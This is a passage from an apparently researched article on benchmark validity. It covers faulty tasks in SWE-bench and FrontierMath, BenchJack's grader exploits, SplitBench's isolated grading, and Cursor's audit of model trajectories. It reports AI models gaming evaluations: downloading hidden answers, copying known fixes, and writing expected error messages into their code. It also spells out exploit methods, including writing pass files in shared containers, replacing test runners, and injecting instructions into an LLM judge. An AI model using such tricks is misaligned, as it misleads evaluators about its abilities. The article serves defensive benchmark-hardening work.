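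- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. In a task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, new users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests supplied one every time.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. A task from the software tool Flipt involved an "is not one of" rule. The number 3 was not on the list, so the rule should have returned true, but the test expected false. The project had contained this bug at the time, and the benchmark had copied the test.

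The NodeBB and Flipt examples come from an independent auditor who used Claude to review 100 randomly chosen tasks. The auditor published the results and urged people not to adopt the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it in February 2026.

According to OpenAI, the two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. The engineers could give a task several labels, which made an overlap more likely, and the figure doesn't measure how often the reviews agreed that a task was broken at all. The totals imply that they agreed on at least 163 broken tasks (200 + 249 − 286) and at most 200. Including the tasks that both cleared, the reviews reached the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the 286.

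OpenAI regards the agents' lower count as a sign that they were conservative. The engineers may well have seen faults that the agents missed, especially in low-coverage tests. But people who review only suspect tasks may also come to expect a fault in every one.

Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults there went uncounted. Reviewing a random sample of them would give an estimate of how many were broken. If the engineers had reviewed 50 and judged five broken, that would suggest about 44 broken tasks among the 445 and raise the engineers' figure from 34% to about 40%. Even if they had found none, the true rate among the unflagged tasks could still be as high as about 6%. Mixing the sample in with the flagged tasks, without telling the reviewers which were which, would also show whether they were too ready to find fault.

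### How a model can pass a broken task

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

The minimum number of broken tasks the model passed depends on whose count of broken tasks one uses. A score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 587 + 249 − 731 = 105 of them. If 200 are broken, the minimum is 56. Both figures assume that it passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 153 of the 249 broken ones, or 61%.

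Low-coverage tests let incomplete work through, which explains part of this but probably not all of it. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, though a few of those may also have had weak tests.

A task can also be unfair without being impossible. If the tests require a class name that the instruction never gives, most programmers will choose a different name, but a few will happen to choose the right one. A model that has learned the project's naming conventions will choose it more often, and more often still if the original code was in its training data or it finds that code during the run. Some of the 249 tasks may also be sound ones that the reviewers misjudged.

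Weak tests inflate the score and overly strict ones lower it, so the 80.3% can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on the model's ability. Reading the solutions that passed broken tasks would help show why they passed. An incomplete solution points to weak tests, while a complete one that uses an unusual name the task doesn't state raises the question of where the model got it.

### What counts as broken

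Another independent auditor reviewed all of SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's higher figures of 27.4% and 34.1%, because the auditor counted only ambiguous tasks and tests that were too narrow. The auditor excluded lenient tests because they don't make a task unsolvable.

Leaving out the tasks where low coverage was the leading fault brings OpenAI's figures down as well:

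Agents: 27.4% − 4.1% = 23.3%

Engineers: 34.1% − 9.4% = 24.7%

Both are now close to the top of the independent range. The match is only rough, because the auditor described the work in a short online comment and covered tasks that OpenAI's reviewers never saw. Still, much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether the definition includes lenient tests. They can be left out of a check on whether models are failing unfairly, but have to be included to learn whether a pass shows that the model solved the task.

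The voting rule matters too. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 70% chance of spotting a real fault and a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to call a task broken | Real faults caught | Sound tasks wrongly called broken |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.8% | 67% |
| Three of five | 84% | 5.8% |
| All five | 17% | 0.03% |

These numbers are invented. A real panel usually helps less, because reviewers often make the same mistakes. But the same five opinions could still produce very different headline rates, so auditors should report how many votes they required and how they handled disagreements.

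### Why the sample matters on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro because of problems with the earlier SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict about how a programmer should write the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instruction didn't mention, and a further 5.1% had other problems.

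One of the overly strict tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to change the diagrams Pylint draws. The original programmer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. A model that makes the same change without a function of that name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the other common fault. The original programmer fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three, but the instruction describes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that one correctly but still failed the tests.

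OpenAI called these two faults "narrow" and "wide" tests in February and renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts" in the later audit. The old names are easy to misread because a "wide" test rejects correct work, whereas Wang and colleagues call a test "too broad" when it accepts wrong work.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, and a test that rejects correct solutions will often cause such failures. The 82 faulty tasks found in the audit are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so at least that share is faulty. The audit provides little evidence about lenient tests, because o3 would usually have passed those tasks and OpenAI would not have selected them for review.

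Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode flagged only 21 of the 500 tasks as having major faults. If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82, it caught at most about a quarter of the tasks with serious faults. The two audits used different thresholds, and Wang and colleagues would rate some of OpenAI's faults as minor. Still, a low count from a static audit is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound, even if experts have already filtered it.

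OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of these faults and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. After the audit of SWE-bench Pro, it also stopped recommending that benchmark. OpenAI attributes many of the faults in both benchmarks to their source material. Programmers write tests to check their own changes, and they discuss the details with colleagues. They have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who has read only the original description of the problem.

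### Correcting FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose to repair its benchmark, FrontierMath. The benchmark originally had 350 mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contained 50 at research level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader checks the result.

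When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The errors came from ambiguous problem statements, wrong answers in the key and faults in the checking code. Epoch AI expected the share to fall as it fixed errors.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked the flags.

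The corrected version came out on June 12. According to the change list on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. That is six times the original estimate. It is also more than the third that Epoch AI announced in May, so Epoch AI must have found more errors between the two dates.

The precision of the AI flags is unknown because Epoch AI didn't publish how many its reviewers rejected. It also didn't break down the 147 by type of error. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical errors", which fits problems where a minor slip changes the final answer.

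Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others, possibly because research-level problems are harder to repair. Few people can work out the correct answer to one, and even fewer can check it.

Scores rose sharply. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported scores for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version, and The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results, lists the same model's scores on the new one. The formula for a faulty grader helps to explain the change. If every faulty problem rejected all correct answers, and the model was equally good at the faulty and the sound problems, its true success rate would be the old score divided by the share of sound problems:

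| Problems | Faulty in version 1 | Old score | Predicted score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 42.7% | 50% | 50 / 0.573 = 87% | 82.5% |
| Tier 4 | 38.0% | 38% | 38 / 0.62 = 61% | 58.5% |

The predictions come close, which suggests that most of the faulty problems were almost impossible to pass. A model is very unlikely to arrive at the particular wrong number in a faulty answer key, whereas in SWE-bench Pro it may guess the function name that a strict test requires.

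The calculation works less well for GPT-5.5. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026), another newsletter, reports that the model's Tier 4 score at its "xhigh" reasoning setting rose from 35% to 73%, but the formula predicts about 56%. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the new Tier 4 has only 41 private problems and each score has a standard error of about seven points. The choice of problems to correct may also contribute. A model can best spot a wrong answer in the key when it can solve the problem itself, so an AI-assisted review will tend to correct problems that models can solve and miss errors in the rest.

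Epoch AI says that model rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors removed a similar share of each model's correct answers. Such errors shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. With 42% of the problems unpassable, a true lead of ten points would have appeared as a lead of about six. Version 1 was therefore still a fair guide to which model was better at mathematics, although its scores were a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

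### Whether to fix, remove or retire

A maintainer should fix a task when its purpose is clear and someone can verify the repair. Often the maintainer can change either the instruction or the tests. In the Pylint task, the maintainer could tell the model to write a function called `get_annotation`, or could rewrite the tests to examine the finished diagram. Rewriting the tests takes more work but leaves the model free to design its own solution.

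Instructions can be too detailed. To make strict tests fair, SWE-bench Pro attaches a list of requirements to each task, describing how the original programmers built the feature. The auditor of the 100 random tasks found that these lists often included details that no test checked. These details leave the model less to work out for itself, so the score is a weaker measure of its ability to design software.

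Repairs can also introduce new faults, as the extra answer options in MMLU-Pro did. For a coding task, running the tests on four programs catches many of these faults. The tests should fail the unmodified program and an incomplete solution, and pass the reference solution and a correct solution written in a different way. In mathematics, an expert should derive the new answer independently. Agreement among several models isn't enough, because the models may all make the same mistake.

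Removing a task makes sense when nobody can establish the right answer, or when a repair would turn it into a different task. Removal leaves fewer tasks, so each one counts for more and scores are noisier. Each problem in FrontierMath's private Tier 4 set used to be worth 2.1 points and is now worth 2.4. Removing failed tasks also always raises scores. Maintainers who start with the tasks that strong models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, should therefore check some of the tasks those models pass just as closely. They should also decide what to do with each task before calculating the effect on the rankings, especially if their own model is being tested.

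Retiring a benchmark is better than correcting it when the faults are too widespread to repair or the answers have leaked. Correcting the tests in SWE-bench Verified would still have left models with memorized solutions. FrontierMath was easier to save because most of its problems were private and many of the errors were apparently small. Deleting the 249 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the engineers judged broken would have been a quick alternative, but 445 of the remaining 482 had passed only an automatic filter, so the shorter benchmark would have looked more thoroughly checked than it was.

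### Rescoring the models and reporting the change

Old scores need updating after a repair, and the amount of work depends on what changed. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page.

To fix the fault in the grader, Epoch AI regraded the models' earlier answers, which were still valid attempts at the same problem. GPT-5 Pro and four settings or versions of GPT-5.2 gained credit. Regrading wouldn't have fixed the fault in the problem statement, because the models had answered the wrong question. Epoch AI instead gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two solved it. The threshold saved money at a small risk to fairness, since a weaker model might have solved the corrected problem but wasn't tested on it.

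| What changed | How to update the scores |
|---|---|
| The grader or the answer key | Grade the saved answers again |
| The instruction or the environment | Run the models again on that task |
| A task was removed | Recalculate the average without it |
| The harness or its limits | Run the whole benchmark again |

It is worth keeping the full output of every run, because some updates only require rescoring the saved answers. When models have to run again, all of them should get the same number of attempts, including those that passed before. Giving a second chance only to the models that failed would raise their scores through luck alone. If a model does the grading, the same model should produce the old and new scores, because a different judge can change the scores and the ranking.

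The same FrontierMath page shows why a mistaken problem statement can be hard to spot from scores. In one public problem, the statement didn't match the question the author intended. Several models correctly answered the question as written, and the grader marked them wrong.

Every change that can affect a score needs a new version number, and every published score should include the version number. Epoch AI moved to version 1.1.0 when it gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and to 1.1.4 after the January repairs. Without those numbers, a reader could mistake the effect of a larger token allowance or a corrected problem for an improvement in the model.

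The maintainer should show the old and new scores side by side for the same model under the same settings. A chart that joins a version 1 score to a version 2 score would show GPT-5.4 Pro improving by more than 30 points on Tiers 1 to 3, even though the model hadn't changed. Models without a new score should stay on the old chart. Epoch AI keeps the version 1 results on a separate page marked "old", so readers can check earlier claims against the version in use at the time.

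The list of changes should identify each task, its fault and the repair. Maintainers of a private benchmark can't publish its problems, but they can give the number of faults of each type. Maintainers should also report how many flags the reviewers examined and how many they rejected. OpenAI published enough of these figures for readers to calculate that its engineers upheld 87% of the filter's flags. FrontierMath's list gives the number of problems that Epoch AI corrected and removed in each tier, but a maintainer deciding whether to trust a similar AI review would also need to know how often FrontierMath's AI review was wrong.

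## How to test whether the scoring can be cheated

A benchmark with clear instructions and a correct answer key can still produce meaningless scores. Suppose the tests for the task of sorting customer records accept every correct solution, but run in the container where the model worked, and the harness reads the result from a file there. A model that can write to that file can give itself a pass without sorting the records.

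In the formula for a faulty grader, S = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)g, such a trick raises g, the chance that incorrect work passes. If the trick works on every task, g is 1, and a model that solves nothing scores 100%.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that a model succeeds at the task exactly when it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring marks the task as passed exactly when the model has succeeded.

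A model can cheat a grader by altering how its work is scored or by reading data it should not use. In machine-learning tasks, for example, *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) distinguishes changing the evaluation script from using the held-out test data during training. The two need different defences, because making a file read-only stops a model from altering it but not from copying any answers it contains.

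### Eight kinds of misplaced trust

BenchJack is an AI auditor that attacks graders. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe how they built it. They are a different group from the makers of Auto Benchmark Audit. They began with reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

- **Isolation failure.** The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can change files or programs that the grader depends on. SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in a container that includes the model's changes. The harness restores the original test files but keeps any new files, including ones that affect how the test program reports results.
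- **Answers shipped with the test.** The model can reach the answers during the run. NetArena, a set of network-management tasks, keeps 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository.
- **Remote code execution.** The grader runs the model's answer as code when it should only read it as text. In AgentBench's database tasks, an answer could change the comparison that the grader uses for all later tasks.
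- **Prompt injection.** WebArena, which tests models on websites, uses a language model to judge some of the answers. It inserts each answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends, so the judge may follow an instruction that the answer contains.
- **Weak string matching.** The grader looks for the right word or number and ignores everything around it. On some WebArena tasks, an answer that lists hundreds of numbers passes because the right one is among them.
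- **Gaps in the evaluation logic.** The scoring code has a route that skips the real check. In MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, an error during scoring produced an empty score, and later steps didn't treat that as a failure.
- **Trusting untrusted output.** The harness accepts a report that the model could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, reads each score from a folder that the model can write to.
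- **Excessive permissions.** The model gets powers that the task doesn't require. AgentBench's database container runs with administrator rights and can control other containers on the same computer. This rarely breaks a benchmark by itself, but it makes the other flaws more dangerous.

The eight classes of flaw overlap. For example, Wang, Li and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate isolation failure but list its major flaw as trusting untrusted output. They also acknowledge that new kinds of benchmark may have flaws outside these classes.

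*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the list doesn't name, called cross-case interference. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires a single program that works in both Python and C. The tests run it first as Python and then as C in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled C program before the C test begins.

Weak graders also give credit for wrong answers from models that aren't trying to cheat. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by ddkang, describes a WebArena task that asked how long a route would take. An agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

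### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in the published experiments, through three main stages.

The first step is reconnaissance. The agent finds the program that starts the evaluation, the scoring code, the answers and the environment the model works in. It lists all the tasks and every point where something the model controls reaches the grader.

The agent then checks for each of the eight classes of flaw and must report it as present, absent or uncertain, with the file and line that support its conclusion. Conventional programs help by searching for risky patterns, such as code that executes text. They are less useful for errors of logic, which the agent has to find by reading. Each flaw goes into a ledger with its severity and the tasks it affects.

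In the last stage, the agent builds a test exploit and runs it. A script replaces the model and sends prewritten responses through the benchmark's normal software. The agent examines the tasks where the exploit failed, revises the exploit and tries again. A further check looks for rule violations.

The main rule is that the exploit may use only what a model could see and do in a legitimate run. It has to start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent and its usual tools. It can't edit the grader beforehand or depend on a mistake by the person running the test. In the sorting task, the exploit could write a file inside the container, because the model can do that while it works, but it couldn't change the scoring program on the researcher's computer. Without this rule the exercise would be trivial, since anyone who controls the whole evaluation can print any score.

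A score from such a run is stronger evidence than an auditor's opinion. An auditor that only reads the files can criticise a grader without showing that it would mark any answer wrongly, as BenchGuard often did on BIXBench. A working exploit produces answers that the grader does mark wrongly. The script solves none of the tasks, so c is 0 and the formula reduces to S = g. The score therefore measures how often the grader passes this kind of false work, and anyone can rerun the script to check it.

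The evidence depends on the agent following the rule, and some of the published exploits seem to stretch it. In WebArena, the script that stood in for the model also answered calls meant for the judging model, which a model under test wouldn't normally receive. The script had also obtained the reference answers, so it might have satisfied an independent judge on many of those tasks, but the experiment didn't test this. The MLE-bench exploit downloaded the original competition data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat.

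### What the attacks found

Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had released a smaller set of results in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that their exploits scored 100% on five of eight benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth, without solving a task. The exploits scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

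The BenchJack paper followed in May, covering ten benchmarks and reporting 219 distinct flaws. The exploits passed nearly all the tasks on nine of the benchmarks, now including all 369 in OSWorld. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked on all 300 database tasks but not on the other 603. SkillsBench had the lowest rate of the other nine, at 79 of 88 tasks. The nine failures there came from problems loading the containers, so they don't show that the grader can block the exploit.

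Many of the 219 flaws affect a single task, some can't be exploited on their own, and the paper gives no precision figure for them, so 219 is not a count of successful attacks. The count is also a poor measure of the danger. Isolation failures were less common than several other classes of flaw, but a single one often exposed every task in a benchmark. A maintainer with a long list of flaws should therefore start with those that affect the whole benchmark, even if there are only one or two.

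An attacker with less information finds fewer exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks but didn't show them the graders. The models found working exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack's exploit for Terminal-Bench worked on all 241 tasks in its run. The two studies used different task sets and different methods. BenchJack read the grading code and looked for one weakness common to every task, while the models in the other study had to guess how each grader worked.

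### Why one round of patches is rarely enough

BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark. After it produces an exploit, another coding agent uses the exploit and the list of flaws to patch the benchmark. BenchJack then attacks the patched version. The cycle repeats until BenchJack can't find another working exploit or the remaining flaws require a new design.

Wang, Li and colleagues first tried a single round on all ten benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but testing only those exploits would have made the patches look more successful than they were. The table shows how many tasks BenchJack could pass by cheating before the patches, and how many it could pass with a new attack afterwards.

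| Benchmark | Before the patches | New attack after one round |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 of 903 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 of 731 (23%) |
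| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 of 241 (95%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 of 812 (6%) |

Many patches blocked one exploit but left the flaw that allowed it. In SkillsBench, a cleanup step deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger files. OSWorld includes impossible tasks, and the right response is to say so. A model could pass these by giving up immediately, so the patch required other actions first. The new exploit was to wait a few turns before giving up.

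Wang, Li and colleagues then ran three rounds on AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena, the four benchmarks where the first patches had more than halved the rate. The rate ended below 10% on all four and reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena. AgentBench started at 33%, although the paper describes the starting point as near 100%.

A falling rate can also mean that the benchmark has become harder to pass honestly. One OSWorld patch gives a zero on any task where the expected answer comes from the computer the model controls. This stops a cheating model from changing both sides of the comparison, but honest solutions to those tasks also get a zero. BenchJack's loop has an attacker and a defender, but no separate agent to confirm that correct work still passes.

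Zhong and colleagues check that patches to a grader don't block honest solutions. In their loop, one model attacks the grader, a second patches it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The loop keeps the patch only if the honest attempt passes. The honest attempts need to be varied, as the researchers found on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. To save money, they tested the patches there only against the reference solution. Some patches blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and nobody noticed because the reference solution didn't use it.

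Attackers that had played no part in the repairs then tested the repaired benchmarks. The repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on KernelBench from 76% to 0%, although the weaker Gemini 3 Flash had made the patches. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, they cut it only from 39% to 17%, and from 50% to 39% when the attacker received descriptions of known exploits.

The difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks grade tasks. The 100 KernelBench tasks in the study use the same grader, so a patch for one protects the others. The final grader for one task contained code written while repairing 13 others. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests and can have several unrelated weaknesses. A task from another command-line benchmark required a virtual display with three resolutions. Models found three separate ways to fake the result, and blocking one would have left the other two open.

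### Separating the grader from the model's environment

Patches fail most often when the model and the grader share an environment. If a model has full control of a container, it can alter any program that runs there, including one that a maintainer adds to detect cheating. One Terminal-Bench patch marked the test output with a secret random code so that the harness could recognise genuine output. But the model could replace the program that ran the tests, and the false result would then carry the correct code. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that such flaws are design choices that should be reversed, because a patch inside the container can't take control of it away from the model.

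In their results, the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader's data came from outside the model's control, for example from a different user account, process or container. The patches to SWE-bench Pro interpreted test results in a separate environment, made the working folder read-only and blocked network access. The new attack reached 23% of its tasks, compared with 80% for SWE-bench Verified, where the patches changed less of the structure. Hao Wang told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stages of traditional software development.

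A second container isn't sufficient by itself. The grader has to run the model's code to test it, and that code can then interfere with anything it can reach. Houlamy and colleagues note that the SWE-bench harness already applies the model's changes in a fresh container, but then reads the verdict from a log produced in that container. They also cite Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader into a clean container and repeatedly strengthened it. Among attackers that could read the grader, the strongest still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

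Their own system, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. Suppose a model has to add a feature to a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". SplitBench grades it in four steps:

1. When the model finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a new environment.
2. A trusted program outside that environment, called the Oracle, sends in the test input, "abcdef".
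3. The model's code runs and returns an output.
4. The Oracle compares the output with "ace" and decides the result.

The expected answer never enters the environment where the model's code runs. The code can return any text, but it can't mark its own result as a pass, even if it takes over that environment. Each test, or group of tests that the benchmark normally runs together, gets a fresh environment, so one can't interfere with the next.

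Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, to SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. SplitBench rejected all 429 attacks in a test set, while the original graders had accepted 230 of them. This is weak evidence that SplitBench resists cheating, because each converted task had to reject those attacks before it counted as finished.

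A harder test used new attackers that could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. According to Houlamy and colleagues, none of the rest exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks. If the tests check only a few inputs, a program that handles just those inputs will pass even if the Oracle keeps the answers secure.

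The trusted side needs protection too. In one converted task, the Oracle used a number from the model's output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the computer's memory. The Oracle therefore has to limit and check everything it receives.

Separating the answers from the model also doesn't help if they are already public. MLE-bench's patches removed the private answers from the model's container, but BenchJack still passed 74 of 75 tasks. The hidden test data came from public competition data, and a model with internet access could match the two to find the answers. MLE-bench needs new test data or a restricted network.

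The same principle works for tasks that don't have ordinary software tests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a system in which an agent tries to improve scientific machine-learning models. The agent has no access to the held-out test set, and a separate evaluation agent calculates the score with a standard program instead of code the first agent wrote.

### A working order for the checks

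Wang, Li and colleagues turned their eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. A maintainer can work through the main points in this order, starting with a test that takes little effort:

1. **Submit nothing.** Run an agent that gives an empty response to every task. Any task it passes has a fault in its scoring. Then try an agent that lists every plausible answer. The slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* report that both tricks worked on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents.
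2. **List what the grader reads.** Include files, logs, web pages and the programs that the tests call. For each one, ask what would happen if the model controlled it.
3. **Move the grading out.** Copy the model's work into a separate environment and judge the results somewhere the model's code can't reach. Keep the answers and hidden tests out of both places where that code runs.
4. **Remove unnecessary permissions.** Give the model only the network access and file access that each task requires, without administrator rights or control of the host computer.
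5. **Treat answers as data.** Check that each answer has the expected format, and never run it as part of the grader. If a model judges the answers, mark clearly where each one begins and ends, require a verdict in a fixed format and compare it with simple rules where possible.
6. **Try to pass with wrong answers.** Test near misses, unusual number formats and answers with extra text. Make sure that crashes and missing results count as failures.
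7. **Attack the whole benchmark.** Use BenchJack or a similar agent, and require a working exploit that follows the legitimate-run rule.
8. **Repair and repeat.** After each patch, run a fresh attack and several different honest solutions.

Most of the smaller repairs depend on the third step, though maintainers may be tempted to leave it until last because it can take a lot of work on an existing benchmark. For example, a strict format check is of little use if the model can replace the program that performs it.

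BenchJack is also available as a set of instructions for an ordinary coding agent, which makes the seventh step easier to set up. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that this version has fewer safeguards and can report flaws that don't exist. They used the full version for their published results.

### Exploitable benchmarks and honest models

An exploitable benchmark may never have been exploited. As BenchJack acknowledges, its results don't show that any published score is false, and some of the exploits might be hard for a model to create during a real test. An auditor has been told to attack and can study the grader at length, while a model under test usually has a task to finish and may never see the grading code.

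The objection is a sound defence of past scores, because a 100% result from BenchJack doesn't mean that the models on that leaderboard cheated. You need the trajectories to tell whether they did, and those show that models cheat in some real runs.

A shortcut can distort later results even if current agents don't use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined a benchmark called AutoLab and found 24 tasks with shortcuts that could affect the score. Several agents completed such tasks with genuine solutions. The paper accepts this as evidence about those attempts, but argues that a benchmark's validity can't depend on current agents choosing not to use a shortcut. A more capable model may notice a shortcut that earlier ones missed, and one trained to maximise scores may be more willing to use it. The same score could then come from genuine solutions for one model and shortcuts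 for another, and readers couldn't tell which from the leaderboard.

Finding no exploit is much weaker evidence than finding one. On one KernelBench task, the grader compared the speed of the model's program with that of a reference program. An attacker with access to the grading code slowed down the reference program and achieved a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. Attackers with such access used this kind of exploit twice, but it never appeared in 49 attempts without access.

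Even if every attempt without access had a 2% chance of finding that exploit, 49 attempts in a row would all fail about 37% of the time (0.98^49). A model that takes the benchmark thousands of times during development would have many more chances to find it. The calculation assumes that future attackers are no better than the ones in the test.

The zero rates for OSWorld and WebArena therefore mean that BenchJack, running on one coding agent, couldn't find another exploit after three rounds of repairs. A maintainer who reports such a result should state which model attacked the benchmark, how many attempts and how much time it had, and whether it could read the grader. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends a new audit whenever the task environment, grader, harness or scoring rule changes. A new audit is also worthwhile when a much stronger attacking model becomes available,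 even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

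## How to check whether a pass was earned

In one task from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks, the model must work out which records in telecom data refer to the same entity. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of this task that received the same passing score. In one, the model wrote a program that matched the records using the files supplied with the task. In the other, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The grader ran in its own environment and worked as designed, but it checked only the finished file, which did not show how the model had produced it.

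To tell such passes apart, an auditor can read the trajectory to see where the answer came from in a particular run, or the maintainer can block the suspected source and rerun the model to see how much the score depended on it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, did both in a 2026 study of SWE-bench Pro.

### Reading the trajectories

The original solution to each SWE-bench Pro task is usually online because the tasks come from past changes to public software. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used these solutions. Cursor built an auditing agent and had it read 731 of the model's trajectories, the same number as the benchmark's public tasks. The auditor saw the task description and everything the model did, but not whether the run passed. Hiding the result matters because an auditor that knows a run passed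 a very hard task may look for reasons to call it suspicious.

The auditor judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix in each run, and concluded that it had in 63% of the successful ones. In 57% of the runs, the model found the original change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the version history inside the container for the later change that fixed the bug. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

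Retrieval is one of the easier kinds of cheating to spot, because the model has to issue a command to fetch the answer. In one run, it queried GitHub for the list of files that the original fix had changed. The auditor still has to judge whether the model then copied the fix or only read about the bug and wrote its own. Jain reports no human check of these judgments, so the auditor's precision and recall are unknown.

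### Closing off the answers

Cursor then ran the models in a stricter harness. Before each run, it replaced the project's version history with a single entry, and it restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked internet access, except through a proxy that let the models download software packages from an approved list of sites.

Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. With 731 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain the two large falls.

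The fall for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than the 63% might suggest. The percentages convert to these approximate numbers of tasks:

Passes with open access = 0.871 × 731 ≈ 637

Passes that retrieved the fix = 0.63 × 637 ≈ 401, or 55% of all tasks

Passes with closed access = 0.730 × 731 ≈ 534

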